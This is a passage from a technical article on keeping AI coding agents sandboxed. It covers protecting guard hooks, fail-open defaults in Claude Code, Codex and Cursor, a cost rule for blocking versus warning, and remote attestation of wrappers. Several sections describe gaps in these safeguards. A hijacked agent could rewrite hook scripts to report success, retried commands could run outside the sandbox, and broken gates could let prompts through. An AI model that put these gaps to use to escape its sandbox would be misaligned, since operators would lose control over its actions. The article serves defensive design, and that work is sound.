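The admission rule handles the first three routes well because the sandbox surrounds the whole pod, regardless of which copy of the agent starts inside or what starts it. But the rule has no effect on an agent that a developer runs on a laptop. There, a virtual machine has a similar advantage, provided the agent isn't also installed on the host.

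A separate program can look for changed settings. Apache Magpie's sandbox-lint, for example, compares an agent's configuration with a required baseline. For the coding agent Antigravity, its checks include whether the terminal sandbox is on and whether file access is limited to the workspace. It would find a deleted rule, but not a fault like those of April 2026, when Claude Code ignored settings files that still contained the right rules.

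### Protecting the check itself

A check is of little use if the agent or an accidental edit can disable it, so claude-sandbox protects both its hook scripts and the settings that make Claude Code run them. The settings are in /etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json, which users can't override from their own settings. The scripts are in /usr/libexec/claude-sandbox, owned by root, the administrator account, and are read-only inside the sandbox.

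An earlier version of the project put the hooks in the user's own settings, in ~/.claude. That folder is writable even in a wrapped session, so a hijacked agent could have changed a script there to report success every time. The installer now removes those entries. It leaves a company's existing managed settings in place and adds the hooks to them.

The read-only protection comes from the sandbox, so an unwrapped session doesn't have it. If the agent also runs as root, which is likely in the dev containers that claude-sandbox is built for, it could rewrite the scripts. The gate reduces this risk by blocking the user's prompts in an unwrapped session before the model can act on them. But if the user overrides the gate, the agent gets a chance to change the guard.

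Anthropic lets an administrator set a wrapper's path in managed settings, which override any path in the user's settings or shell. But a user who can edit the script at that path can remove the sandbox without changing the setting, so the script needs protection too.

More checks can't solve this completely. If a second script checks before each session that nobody has altered the first, someone could alter the second script, or it could fail to run. A third script would have the same weakness. The chain has to end in something that people rely on without a further check, and the agent should at least be unable to change it.

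| Design | Where the chain ends |
|---|---|
| `claude daemon status` | Claude Code's report about its own service |
| Container runtime's record | The runtime and the administrators who control it |
| Host's view of processes | The host's kernel and its administrator |
| Program off PATH, updater off | Root in the container, and users who don't go around the wrapper |
| claude-sandbox's hooks | Root in the container, the kernel, and Claude Code, which has to run the hooks |
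| SELinux or AppArmor | The kernel and anyone who can change its security policy |
| Kubernetes admission rule | The API server, anyone who can change the rule, and the runtime on each machine |
| SPIRE | The server's signing keys, the local service, the kernel, and the platform that identifies the machine |
| Edera's zones | Edera's management program and the software that runs the virtual machines, along with the SPIRE server |

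claude-sandbox says that nobody can accidentally disable its guard unless root deletes the policy file. That is a reasonable claim about edits to settings, but it assumes that Claude Code reads the file and runs the hooks. A bug in Claude Code could disable the guard while the file remained intact, and a different agent program would ignore it.

Configuration mistakes can also undermine the end of a chain. Teleport, another product that issues SPIFFE credentials, reads facts about processes from /proc, and its *Workload Attestation* documentation describes a setting for that directory's location. If an administrator sets the location wrongly, an attacker could supply false facts and obtain a credential meant for a different program. The credential's signature would still be valid, so the service that received it would have no reason to reject it.

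## What do coding agents do when their sandbox cannot start?

Some coding agents keep running without the sandbox. Claude Code does this by default, according to Anthropic, and so does the command-line agent described in Bike4Mind's *Sandbox Troubleshooting*. Some February 2026 versions of Cursor's command-line agent fell back to a list of approved commands, according to users in the forum thread *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a warning but doesn't explain what happens to later commands.

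A wrapper can refuse to start an agent by not calling exec. The claude-sandbox wrapper does this when its networking tools are missing. A built-in sandbox is part of an agent that is already running, so its developers have to decide what the agent should do if the sandbox cannot start. It can stop (failing closed) or run commands without the sandbox (failing open).

### The products compared

These defaults change quickly, so the table gives a date for each product where available. The GitLab row is based on test code for GitLab's VS Code extension, which lists two causes for a sandbox warning.

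| Product | Cause of failure | What happens to commands | Where the user sees it | Setting that forces a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | A required package is missing, or the platform is unsupported | They run unsandboxed | The /sandbox panel, and a startup warning at least until May | failIfUnavailable |
| Claude Code in an unprivileged container, October 2026 | Bubblewrap can't mount /proc | They fail, and Claude may retry them outside the sandbox | The command's error message | allowUnsandboxedCommands, set to false, stops the retries |
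| Codex, May 2026 | There is no bwrap on PATH | Codex uses a bundled helper instead | A startup warning | Not needed if the helper works |
| Codex, May 2026 | The helper can't create a user namespace | OpenAI doesn't say | A startup warning | None described |
| Cursor's command-line agent, February 2026 versions | Unknown | They run without full isolation, subject to an allowlist | A message in the terminal | None mentioned in the thread |
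| GitLab's VS Code extension, undated | The platform is unsupported, or packages are missing | Unclear | A warning in the editor | Unclear |
| Bike4Mind's command-line agent, undated | The sandbox program is missing | They run unsandboxed | A warning when the user turns the sandbox on | Unclear |

### Failure at startup and failure at each command

Claude Code checks at startup that it has the packages its sandbox needs. On Linux these include bubblewrap and socat, a relay that carries network traffic to the sandbox's proxy. If a package is missing, every shell command in the session runs with the user's full access. Claude Code won't detect a newly installed package until it restarts.

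A sandbox can also pass the startup check and then fail each time Claude runs a command. Anthropic describes this problem in containers that lack special privileges. A session there would probably go like this:

1. Bubblewrap is installed, so Claude Code starts normally with the sandbox on.
2. Claude runs a command. Bubblewrap tries to mount a fresh /proc for it, and the kernel refuses.
3. Bubblewrap exits with an error, so the command never runs.
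4. Claude reads the error and asks to retry the command outside the sandbox.
5. If the user approves, the command runs with no sandbox except the container itself.

The next command fails the same way. A user who keeps approving the retries ends up with an unsandboxed session, even though bubblewrap is installed and the sandbox is still enabled in the settings.

Anthropic's remedy is the enableWeakerNestedSandbox setting, which makes bubblewrap reuse the container's /proc. Sandboxed commands can then see information about other processes in the container. Anthropic recommends the setting only where the container already provides the isolation the user needs.

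A similar failure can occur on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, where the default AppArmor policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, even when the package is installed. A startup check that looked only for the package would miss this.

### Claude Code's three settings

Three settings with similar purposes control what happens in these cases:

- **sandbox.enabled** turns the sandbox on.
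- **sandbox.failIfUnavailable** makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox is on but can't start. It doesn't turn the sandbox on.
- **sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands** determines whether Claude may retry a failed command outside a sandbox that is running. Setting it to false prevents the retry.

The table shows how they combine, following Anthropic's descriptions.

| enabled | failIfUnavailable | allowUnsandboxedCommands | If the sandbox can't start | If a command fails in the sandbox |
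|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true or false | true or false | Claude Code never tries to start it | Commands already run unsandboxed |
| true | false | true | Commands run unsandboxed | Claude may retry outside |
| true | false | false | Commands run unsandboxed | No retry outside |
| true | true | true | Claude Code exits | Claude may retry outside |
| true | true | false | Claude Code exits | No retry outside |

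Only one of the eight possible combinations prevents both the fallback at startup and the later retries. It has the sandbox turned on, failIfUnavailable set to true and allowUnsandboxedCommands set to false. The easiest mistake is probably to leave failIfUnavailable at its default and set only the other two. On a laptop without bubblewrap, every command would then still run unsandboxed, because allowUnsandboxedCommands only takes effect while a sandbox is running, even though its name suggests that false bans all unsandboxed commands.

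The opposite mistake is to set failIfUnavailable and leave retries on. Claude Code then refuses to start on the laptop that lacks bubblewrap, but in the unprivileged container it may start as usual and offer to retry every command outside the sandbox.

An administrator can fix all three values in managed settings, and Claude Code then ignores whatever a developer sets for them. But Claude Code merges lists from several files, so a developer can still add entries to excludedCommands, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Anthropic offers no setting that restricts this list to administrators. With an entry such as "docker \*", every plain docker command runs outside the sandbox, whatever the three settings are.

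Since version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's files can no longer override a developer who has set allowUnsandboxedCommands to false. If an administrator has turned off retries in managed settings, Claude Code also ignores the project's excludedCommands entries.

Even under the strict combination, commands that a developer types at the ! prompt usually run outside the sandbox, as do processes started by mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code. A change of 9 November lets mods written by Claude turn on without asking in some permission modes, even when an administrator has set allowUnsandboxedCommands to false (Anthropic, 2026).

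A strict policy can also lock people out. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows, so failIfUnavailable stops it from starting on those machines. Server-managed settings go to everyone in an organisation, whatever computer they use. Anthropic suggests sending the policy only to macOS and Linux machines, which lets Windows users keep working but without a sandbox. Its other suggestion is to have Windows users run Claude Code in a container or in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

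### How visible Claude Code's fallback has been

Until March 2026, if a user set sandbox.enabled to true on a computer without the required packages, Claude Code would run commands unsandboxed without any message. Anthropic fixed this as a security problem in version 2.1.78, released on 17 March, by adding a visible warning at startup.

Version 2.1.83 added the option to stop, failIfUnavailable, eight days later, on 25 March. An administrator who deploys this setting also has to check that every machine has at least that version, because an older version might treat the setting as an unknown key and start anyway, as older versions do with processWrapper.

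In May, Anthropic's documentation still said that if the sandbox could not start, the agent would by default show a warning and run commands without it. By 21 October the corresponding sentence no longer mentioned a warning. This may be only a change of wording, since no release note from late September onwards says the warning was removed. Even if the agent still shows a warning at startup, nobody is there to read it when the agent runs unattended.

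Since a change on 22 October, commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox need the user's approval before writing to paths on the sandbox's write list if the sandbox is on but can't run. Anthropic adds that "the unsandboxed fallback is refused there", but doesn't explain whether "there" means those commands, those paths or the whole session. The previous day's documentation is clearer and says that ordinary commands run unsandboxed by default when the sandbox can't run.

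Some users may also have thought they had turned the sandbox on when they hadn't. The command `claude remote-control`, which lets a user direct sessions from another device, used to accept the options `--sandbox` and `--no-sandbox`, but neither had any effect. Anthropic removed both on 14 October, and passing either one now makes the command exit with an error.

### Codex

Codex's sandbox covers more than Claude Code's because it applies to the agent's built-in file operations as well as the commands it runs. On Linux, it uses the first program named bwrap on PATH, or a helper bundled with Codex if there isn't one.

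The helper works only if the system lets ordinary programs create user namespaces. OpenAI says Codex shows a startup warning when bwrap is missing and also when the helper can't create the namespace. A warning can therefore appear in two quite different situations:

- Bwrap is missing but the helper works. Commands are still sandboxed, and the warning is advice to install the standard package.
- The helper can't create the namespace. Codex then lacks the means to build its usual sandbox.

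Installing bubblewrap doesn't always remove the warning. On Ubuntu 24.04, Codex may still report that it can't create the namespace, because of the same AppArmor restriction that affects Claude Code. OpenAI tells users to load an AppArmor profile that lets bwrap create the namespace. If that doesn't work, they can turn off the restriction, but only for every program on the machine at once. Ubuntu 25.04 includes the profile, so installing bubblewrap should be enough.

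OpenAI doesn't say whether commands fail or run unsandboxed when no namespace is available. A user can test this with Codex in workspace-write mode, which limits edits to the project directory and any others the user has added. The user asks Codex to run two commands, one that creates an empty file in the project as a control and another that creates one in the home directory as the probe. If Codex asks permission to go beyond the sandbox, the user declines.

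| File in the project | File in the home directory | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Created | Refused | The sandbox works |
| Refused | Refused | Commands can't run, so Codex fails closed |
| Created | Created | Commands run unsandboxed, so Codex fails open |

A full disk could also make both commands fail, so the error messages would help confirm the second result. The test only works if the user has not added the home directory, because otherwise a working sandbox would give the third result.

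### Cursor

When Cursor's command-line agent couldn't start its sandbox, it displayed a message that it was "falling back to allowlist mode for this session". An allowlist is a list of commands that may run without approval. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied in the thread that this was a known issue and that allowlist mode should still work for approving commands, "just without full sandbox isolation".

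Allowlist mode keeps a human decision in place but removes the sandbox's limit on what an approved command can do. If a developer has put the project's test command on the allowlist, a faulty test script could run without a prompt and damage anything the developer can write to. In the sandbox, the same script could damage files only where the sandbox allows writing.

The reports came from people using Macs with Apple chips, on the version of 13 February 2026. Two of them said the sandbox seemed to work in Cursor's editor and failed only on the command line. One added that he couldn't tell whether the editor was really sandboxing commands or falling back without a message, so the lack of a warning there is weak evidence that the problem was limited to the command line.

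One user's team administrator had enabled the sandbox and turned off network access inside it. The command-line agent still fell back when the sandbox couldn't start, so the administrator's setting didn't stop the agent from running without it. A colleague on a newer version of macOS had no problem, so two people on the same team could have had different protection under the same policy.

The 27 February version seemed to fix the fault for one user but not for another. The second user then restarted his terminal program, and the message disappeared. He tested the sandbox by asking the agent to write a line to a file in his home directory, outside the project. When the agent offered several choices, he chose to run the command in the sandbox, and the file appeared.

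One person in the thread reported this, and nobody there confirmed it. His sandbox settings might have allowed the write. If they didn't, his later session was unsandboxed like the earlier one but showed no warning, and only the probe revealed that the sandbox was missing.

### When only part of the sandbox starts

A sandbox consists of several restrictions, and some can take effect while others don't. Linux's Landlock is designed to allow for this. Its first version restricted access to files, and later kernels added other restrictions, including limits on TCP connections from Linux 6.7.

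The Linux kernel's documentation recommends a best-effort approach for programs that have to run on both old and new kernels:

1. The program asks the kernel which version of Landlock it supports.
2. It removes from its list every restriction that this version lacks.
3. It applies the rest.

On Linux 6.6, a program written to restrict both its file access and its TCP connections would start without an error but restrict only its file access. Starting anyway is sensible for a program such as an image viewer, which is safer with some restrictions than with none. It is riskier for a coding agent whose owner relies on the network limit to keep source code from leaving the machine.

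The Landlock project's library for Rust programs lets the developer choose what happens when the kernel lacks a restriction. The default, best effort, applies the rules that the kernel supports. A hard requirement returns an error, so the program can stop. A soft requirement drops the whole set of rules instead of applying part of it. The developer can choose a mode for each restriction, for example by making the network limit a hard requirement and leaving a less important one at best effort. Afterwards the library reports whether the kernel enforces the rules fully, partially or not at all.

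Claude Code's sandbox on Linux has an optional part too, the seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets. If the filter is missing, the file and network restrictions still work, and the /sandbox panel lists it in an extra tab. Since the filter is optional, failIfUnavailable probably doesn't stop a session that lacks it.

The missing filter matters more in WSL2. When a program there starts a Windows program, WSL2 passes the request to Windows through a Unix socket. In May, Anthropic wrote that sandboxed commands couldn't start Windows programs because the sandbox blocked this socket. Its October documentation adds that the block works only if the filter is installed. A user without the filter who had read only the May version could reasonably have believed that the socket was blocked.

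Users can also turn off parts of the sandbox on purpose. The setting filesystem.disabled removes the file restrictions but keeps the network ones. Less obviously, bypassPermissions mode, which skips most approval prompts, lets sandboxed commands reach hosts outside the list of allowed domains unless the user or an administrator has locked that list.

Each configuration in the table has sandbox.enabled set to true on Linux.

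| Configuration | File restrictions | Network restrictions | Unix sockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part in place | On | On | Blocked |
| Seccomp filter missing | On | On | Not blocked |
| filesystem.disabled set to true | Off | On | Blocked |
| bypassPermissions mode with no locked domain list | On | Mostly off, though denied hosts stay blocked | Blocked |

A "sandbox on" status line would be accurate for all four, but a command in the third could overwrite the user's personal files, and one in the fourth could send data to almost any website.

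Even a single restriction can fail in different directions. Claude Code can mask a credential file, which means that sandboxed commands see a placeholder instead of the real secret. Anthropic lists several ways in which this can go wrong on Linux:

- If the file is too large to mask safely, Claude Code blocks access to it.
- If the proxy isn't set up to swap the real secret back in, the placeholder goes to the server and the login fails. The secret stays hidden.
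- If the user's pattern for finding the secret matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file unmasked, and sandboxed commands can read it.

The first two fail closed, so something stops working and the user soon notices. The last fails open, and the command works as well as it would without masking. Anthropic recommends blocking the file outright if the pattern might miss a secret.

A more useful status report would list each restriction separately, with what the user asked for, what is in force and the reason for any difference. For a machine without the seccomp filter, it could read "file writes restricted, network restricted, Unix sockets open because the filter is missing". Claude Code's /sandbox panel already shows much of this information, with the settings Claude Code has worked out in one tab and missing packages in another. Neither tab shows whether the operating system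 refuses a forbidden action. Checking that still requires a probe for each restriction.

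## Should a failed check block the agent or only warn?

A failed check should usually block an agent that runs unattended or can reach valuable credentials. A warning may be enough if someone is watching the session and little is exposed, or if the check often fails in correctly sandboxed sessions.

### The case for blocking

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. When a system wrongly refuses access, the person who needed it soon complains, but wrongly allowed access can go unnoticed because everything keeps working.

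An agent launched outside its sandbox gets access it shouldn't have, which helps explain why claude-sandbox's updater problem lasted for days. If a failed check blocks the agent, the developer finds out about the mistake at the first prompt.

A warning is useless in an unattended run, and even a developer at a desk may miss it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. A warning at the start of one session could scroll out of view before he looks.

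Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is based on, is a precedent for blocking. On Linux it prints an error and exits if it can't find a usable sandbox. A user who wants to continue anyway has to start it with `--no-sandbox`.

Chromium's sandbox is part of the browser, so the browser can check for it at every start. If the sandbox is a separate wrapper, someone has to install a gate that checks for it.

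### The case for warning

A check can fail even when the sandbox works, for instance after a system update. If that blocked the agent, a whole team would have to stop until someone repaired the check. Blocking the agent in the middle of a long task could also leave the work half finished.

People find ways around protections that obstruct them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users who tire of approving commands can turn off every permission prompt with one option, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Developers who run Chromium in containers often put `--no-sandbox` in a startup script, where it can stay long after the problem that prompted it is gone. If someone removes a blocking check because of false alarms, it can no longer stop agents that really were launched outside the sandbox.

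An override can let people continue without removing the gate. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out and lets people inside leave in an emergency, but sets off an alarm. An override for a sandbox check can work similarly if it lets the session continue but keeps the warning.

### A rule for weighing the two

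The choice depends on three quantities:

- p is the chance that a failed check means a real unwrapped launch.
- C is the cost of stopping a session that was fine.
- L is the expected loss from continuing an unwrapped session.

Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it wastes time only when the alarm is false. Continuing has an expected cost of p × L. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

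p > C / (C + L)

If C is $50 and L is $2,000, the threshold is 50 / 2,050, or about 2.4%. Blocking is then worthwhile even if 97 out of 100 alarms are false.

L is the chance of harm multiplied by its cost. An unattended session has a higher chance of harm because nobody is there to interrupt it, and credentials raise the cost because the harm can spread to other systems. The figures below are invented to show the effect, and C is $50 throughout.

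| Session | Chance of harm | Cost of harm | L | Block if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched, no credentials | 0.1% | $20,000 | $20 | 71% |
| Watched, with credentials | 0.1% | $200,000 | $200 | 20% |
| Unattended, no credentials | 1% | $20,000 | $200 | 20% |
| Unattended, with credentials | 1% | $200,000 | $2,000 | 2.4% |

Running unattended can also raise C. If a needless stop at midnight wastes the night's work and costs $500, the threshold in the last row rises to 20%. But L covers only one session. If nobody reads the warning and ten sessions run before someone finds the fault, L is ten times as large, and with C at $50 the threshold falls to about 0.25%.

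The value of p depends on both the check and how common unwrapped launches are. In the earlier example with 10,000 launches, 1% of them unwrapped, the check produced 95 real alarms and 99 false ones. That makes p about 49%, which is high enough to justify blocking in every row except the first. If only one launch in 10,000 were unwrapped, the same check would produce about one real alarm for every 100 false ones. With p at about 1%, a warning would be better even in the last row. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.3% would raise p to about 3% and make blocking worthwhile again in that row.

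So far we have assumed that everyone ignores the warning. Suppose instead that 20% of users stop when they see one, whether the alarm is real or false. Compared with a block, the warning then avoids 80% of the needless stops and lets 80% of the unwrapped sessions continue. The benefit and the harm of warning instead of blocking both fall by 20%, so the threshold stays at 2.4%.

The threshold changes only if users can tell real alarms from false ones. If 90% of users stop at a real alarm and 20% stop at a false one, the warning still allows a tenth of the loss ($200) but avoids four fifths of the needless cost ($40). The threshold becomes 40 / (40 + 200), or about 17%. A warning can therefore replace a block in more cases if it gives users enough detail to judge whether the alarm is real.

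### How often people ignore warnings

The best field evidence comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome and measured how often users continued past them.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing attempt | 9.1% | 18.0% |
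| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users continued past the identity warning most often. It is also the warning most prone to false alarms, because a legitimate but misconfigured website can trigger it. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct.

Chrome showed the identity warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to continue. Akhawe and Felt suggest this repetition may have made Chrome users pay less attention. They also found that users continued past the most common type of identity error more often and more quickly than the others.

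These figures probably apply best to a block that the user can override. The browser warnings filled the page and required a choice before the user could continue, whereas a line of text at the start of an agent's session requires none. The laboratory study *You've Been Warned* tested both kinds of warning with 60 people and simulated phishing emails. Of those who saw a warning that interrupted them, 79% heeded it, but only one participant heeded the passive warning. The study was small, but it suggests that a startup message is much easier to miss than a block.

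People who use coding agents also differ from the average browser user. In Firefox, 18.2% of Linux users continued past malware warnings, compared with 7.1% of Windows users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical skill may make people more willing to take the risk. But Chrome's malware warning showed the opposite pattern, so this is weak evidence about developers.

### Approval for each action

A middle course is to let an agent launched outside its sandbox continue but require a person to approve each action. Cursor's fallback to a list of approved commands was a looser version of this.

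Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a type of Claude Code hook that runs before each tool call and can allow the call, deny it or ask the user. A hook that found no sandbox marker could ask every time. It would miss files that the user mentions with an @ sign, because by default Claude Code adds their contents to the prompt without a tool call. Requiring approval also doesn't suit unattended work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, calls approving every file write and command a safe default, but says that doing so prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

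Even when someone is there to approve a command, the approval may mean little. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure was 93% earlier that year, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Most of the commands were probably safe to approve, so these rates don't prove that people are careless.

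A test by Anthropic gives better evidence because it measured mistakes. Hyrax reports that human reviewers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

If approval catches 13.6% of harmful actions, L falls from $2,000 to about $1,730 and the threshold for blocking rises only from 2.4% to 2.8%, before counting the time people spend on prompts. If a classifier catches 89%, L falls to about $220 and the threshold rises to about 18%. But Anthropic ran this test on its own product, and a classifier's mistakes matter more in an unwrapped session, where no sandbox limits the damage.

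The approval figures apply less directly to a single warning about a missing sandbox, because people see permission prompts all day and a sandbox warning should be rare. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully. Users may just dislike some plans, but the difference between how they respond to plans and to permission prompts suggests that one clear question at launch could get more attention than many small ones later.

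### claude-sandbox's two hooks

claude-sandbox uses both a warning and a block. Its session-start hook looks for the marker and warns if it is missing. If the marker is there, the hook goes on to look for leaked tokens, a connection to the user's login keys, an altered git configuration and visible secrets. It can only warn about any of these, because Claude Code doesn't let a session-start hook stop a session.

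The block comes from the gate, a second hook that runs each time someone submits a prompt:

1. If CLAUDE_CODE_REMOTE is "true", which indicates Anthropic's hosted version, the gate lets the prompt through.
2. If IS_SANDBOX is 1, it lets the prompt through.
3. If CLAUDE_SANDBOX_ALLOW_UNWRAPPED is 1, it lets the prompt through. This is the override.
4. Otherwise it exits with code 2, and Claude Code blocks the prompt.

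Claude Code also runs prompt hooks when a scheduled task fires, when a background agent reports back and when another session sends a message, so the gate can stop some work that begins without anyone typing. But blocking a prompt doesn't stop Claude Code itself, which is already running outside the sandbox, along with its other hooks and any local MCP servers it has started.

The override lets the user carry on, but the session-start warning still appears. This is sensible for someone who needs to work while repairing the sandbox. It becomes less useful if the user sets the override in a shell startup file, because the gate then stays off in every later session and the warning becomes routine. Setting the variable for a single launch avoids this.

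The exemption for the hosted version gives less warning than the override, because it makes both hooks skip their checks. If CLAUDE_CODE_REMOTE were "true" on a laptop by mistake, an unwrapped session would start with no warning. The exemption also relies on Anthropic providing the sandbox. But Anthropic lets organisations host cloud sessions on their own machines, and if the variable is "true" there too, the guard would not check sessions whose isolation depends on the organisation.

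### Keeping the checks separate

The session-start hook runs nine tests besides the marker check, and all nine are also among the 18 checks in /verify-sandbox. A programmer would normally put the shared tests in one file so that a change to a test applies in both places.

claude-sandbox decided against this in June 2026, and not only to keep each script readable. It uses the /verify-sandbox file as a plain-language summary of its threat model, with a reason for each check, and doesn't want to tie that summary to shared code. The project accepts that the lists may drift, partly because it uses a language model as a maintainer and expects reconciling them to be cheap.

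The project's argument that drift causes at most a missed warning doesn't hold when the wrapper ran but one restriction is broken. Suppose someone adds a restriction and includes it in the 18 checks but forgets to add it to the session-start hook. If a later edit breaks that restriction, the marker is still 1, so the gate lets every prompt through. The missing warning would have been the only automatic defence during the session, so the problem goes unnoticed until someone runs /verify-sandbox.

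The project could address this while keeping the files separate. An automatic test could start sandboxes with one restriction removed from each, and confirm that the session-start hook and /verify-sandbox both report the missing restrictions they are supposed to cover. The gate could also block on the most serious faults. Detecting a leaked GitHub token takes only one more comparison, and by the rule above, a leaked token may justify a block as much as a missing marker does.

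### When the gate itself fails

claude-sandbox calls its gate fail-closed. It is when the marker is missing, but Claude Code decides what happens when the gate script can't do its job. By default, only exit code 2 blocks a prompt. Anthropic treats most other failures as non-blocking errors, including exit code 1, the usual sign of failure in Unix programs.

Since version 2.1.295, hook authors can set the onFailure field to "block". The table shows how this setting affects a Bash gate, like claude-sandbox's, on Linux or macOS.

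| What happens | By default | With onFailure set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| The gate finds no marker and exits with code 2 | Prompt blocked | Prompt blocked |
| The script file is missing | Prompt goes through | Prompt blocked |
| The script crashes with code 1 | Prompt goes through | Prompt blocked |
| The script takes longer than 30 seconds | Prompt goes through | Prompt blocked |
| The script has a syntax error | Usually blocked, because Bash exits with code 2 | Prompt blocked |
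| The hook's entry is missing from the settings | Prompt goes through | Prompt goes through |

When a check can't run, whether it blocks the agent by default depends on the exit code its programming language happens to return. *Hook Exit Codes* warns that a Bash syntax error can lock an entire session, while a missing Bash script does not. Python exits with code 2 when it can't find its script, so a missing Python check would normally block the agent.

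Failing open is reasonable for many hooks. A broken script that only adds the current branch name to a prompt shouldn't stop anyone from working. But a developer who installs a safety gate may not expect the same default. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does the opposite for hooks that run as functions. If one times out on a prompt, the SDK blocks the prompt because the function may be acting as a gate.

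A short gate is safer because Claude Code, by default, cancels a gate that runs past the 30-second limit and lets the prompt through. A more thorough gate that made seven network probes one after another, each taking five seconds to time out, would need 35 seconds. claude-sandbox's single comparison should finish almost immediately.

claude-sandbox's documentation from June 2026 doesn't mention onFailure. Adding it to the gate's entry in managed settings would close most of the gaps in the table, but only on machines with a recent enough version of Claude Code, which the project's users get only by rerunning its installer.

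An administrator can test the result by temporarily renaming the gate script, starting a session and submitting a harmless prompt. Claude Code should block the prompt. With this setting, a damaged script also stops everyone who uses it, so the administrator needs a way to repair the script without Claude.

### What the failure message should contain

A useful message states what failed, what is now exposed and how to repair it. For an unwrapped claude-sandbox session, it could read:

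> Claude started without claude-sandbox, so the guard blocked your prompt. This session can reach your SSH keys, your AWS credentials, the GitHub token in `GH_TOKEN` and the internal network. You can fix this by closing the session, running `./install` in your claude-sandbox folder, then opening a new terminal and typing `claude`.

The second paragraph should list what is on the machine, because that helps the user judge L. A user with no cloud credentials may reasonably choose the override, while one with production keys should not. The script can check whether a file or variable exists without printing its contents.

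All three parts belong in the warning's main text. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings, and nobody in their Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". Chrome named the specific error in its main warning, and users' decisions varied considerably with the type of error. Firefox put that information in a later dialog, where it had little effect on their decisions.

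The message also has to reach a person. In Claude Code, plain text that a session-start hook prints goes into Claude's context and doesn't appear on the user's screen. The hook can show the user a warning by returning it in the `systemMessage` field. When a gate blocks a prompt, the user sees the explanation but Claude doesn't, so the user has to be able to follow the repair steps without Claude's help. For unattended runs, the script could also send the message to whoever is responsible for the job.

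The failure message should distinguish a missing sandbox from a check that couldn't run. If the gate script has disappeared, the check can't run, but the session may still be sandboxed, and reinstalling the wrapper might restore the script. A user who reads "sandbox missing" in that case and then finds the sandbox working has less reason to believe the next alarm.

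## Can a remote user be shown that the wrapper ran?

A remote user can be shown, to a degree, that the wrapper ran. If an operator runs an agent on suitable hardware, the platform can sign a statement of which program it loaded, and the user can check the signature. This can link a particular response to a particular wrapper, but it can't prove that the operator isn't also running another copy of the agent without a wrapper.

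### When the user can't inspect the machine

Suppose someone asks a Telegram bot whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The bot's operator claims to run a safety wrapper. The user can't check this by reading /proc on the operator's server or attempting a forbidden action there. The operator may have left the wrapper out through carelessness or to save money, and has the administrator rights to falsify anything an ordinary server reports.

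A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, including from the machine's administrator. Remote attestation uses it to prove what is running:

1. As the environment loads a program, the platform calculates a hash of it, called a measurement.
2. The platform signs the measurement with a key that the operator can't read.
3. The user checks the signature against a certificate from the hardware maker or cloud provider, then compares the measurement with the expected one.

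*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines common terms for this. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier compares that evidence with known good values, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. On Telegram, the user would be the relying party, and a program on the user's own computer could be the verifier.

The expected measurement has to come from a source other than the operator. If the wrapper is open source, the user or someone they trust can build it to get the measurement. AWS's documentation page *Cryptographic attestation* also describes a measurement of the certificate that signed the program. This measurement stays the same across updates, so verifiers don't need a new value for each version. But a check against it passes for anything the certificate's holder signs, so it gives the user little assurance if the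 operator holds the certificate.

A verifier needs to compare the measurements with their expected values as well as check the signature. AWS also issues signed attestation documents to environments running in debug mode, with every measurement set to zero. A verifier that checked only the signature could accept one of these documents.

### Ruling out an old statement

An operator could run the wrapper once, save the signed statement, switch the wrapper off and send every user the saved copy, which would still have a valid signature.

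To prevent someone from reusing an old signed statement, the user sends a nonce, a random value that nobody has used before, and the platform includes it in the statement it signs. Nobody could have known the value earlier, so the platform must have signed the statement after receiving the nonce.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried this with an emulated security chip. A verifier program accepted a fresh statement and rejected it when Sokolov replayed it against a new nonce. This works only if the verifier checks the nonce correctly. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a fault related to this check in an open-source verifier project.

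The nonce is optional in AWS's attestation documents. Without one, a verifier can check a document's age using its timestamp or the dates on its certificate, which AWS says expires three hours after issue. A verifier that relied on the certificate alone could accept a document almost three hours old.

A fresh signature can cover an old measurement because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the platform may have collected the values long before it signed them. If the wrapper started on Monday and a fault altered it in memory on Tuesday, a statement signed on Wednesday could still contain Monday's measurement. An environment variable set at launch has the same weakness and is much easier to forge.

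### Proof-of-Guardrail, step by step

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply remote attestation to an agent's guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs, tool calls or responses and can block them. Their method lets a developer prove that the guardrail ran without publishing the agent itself:

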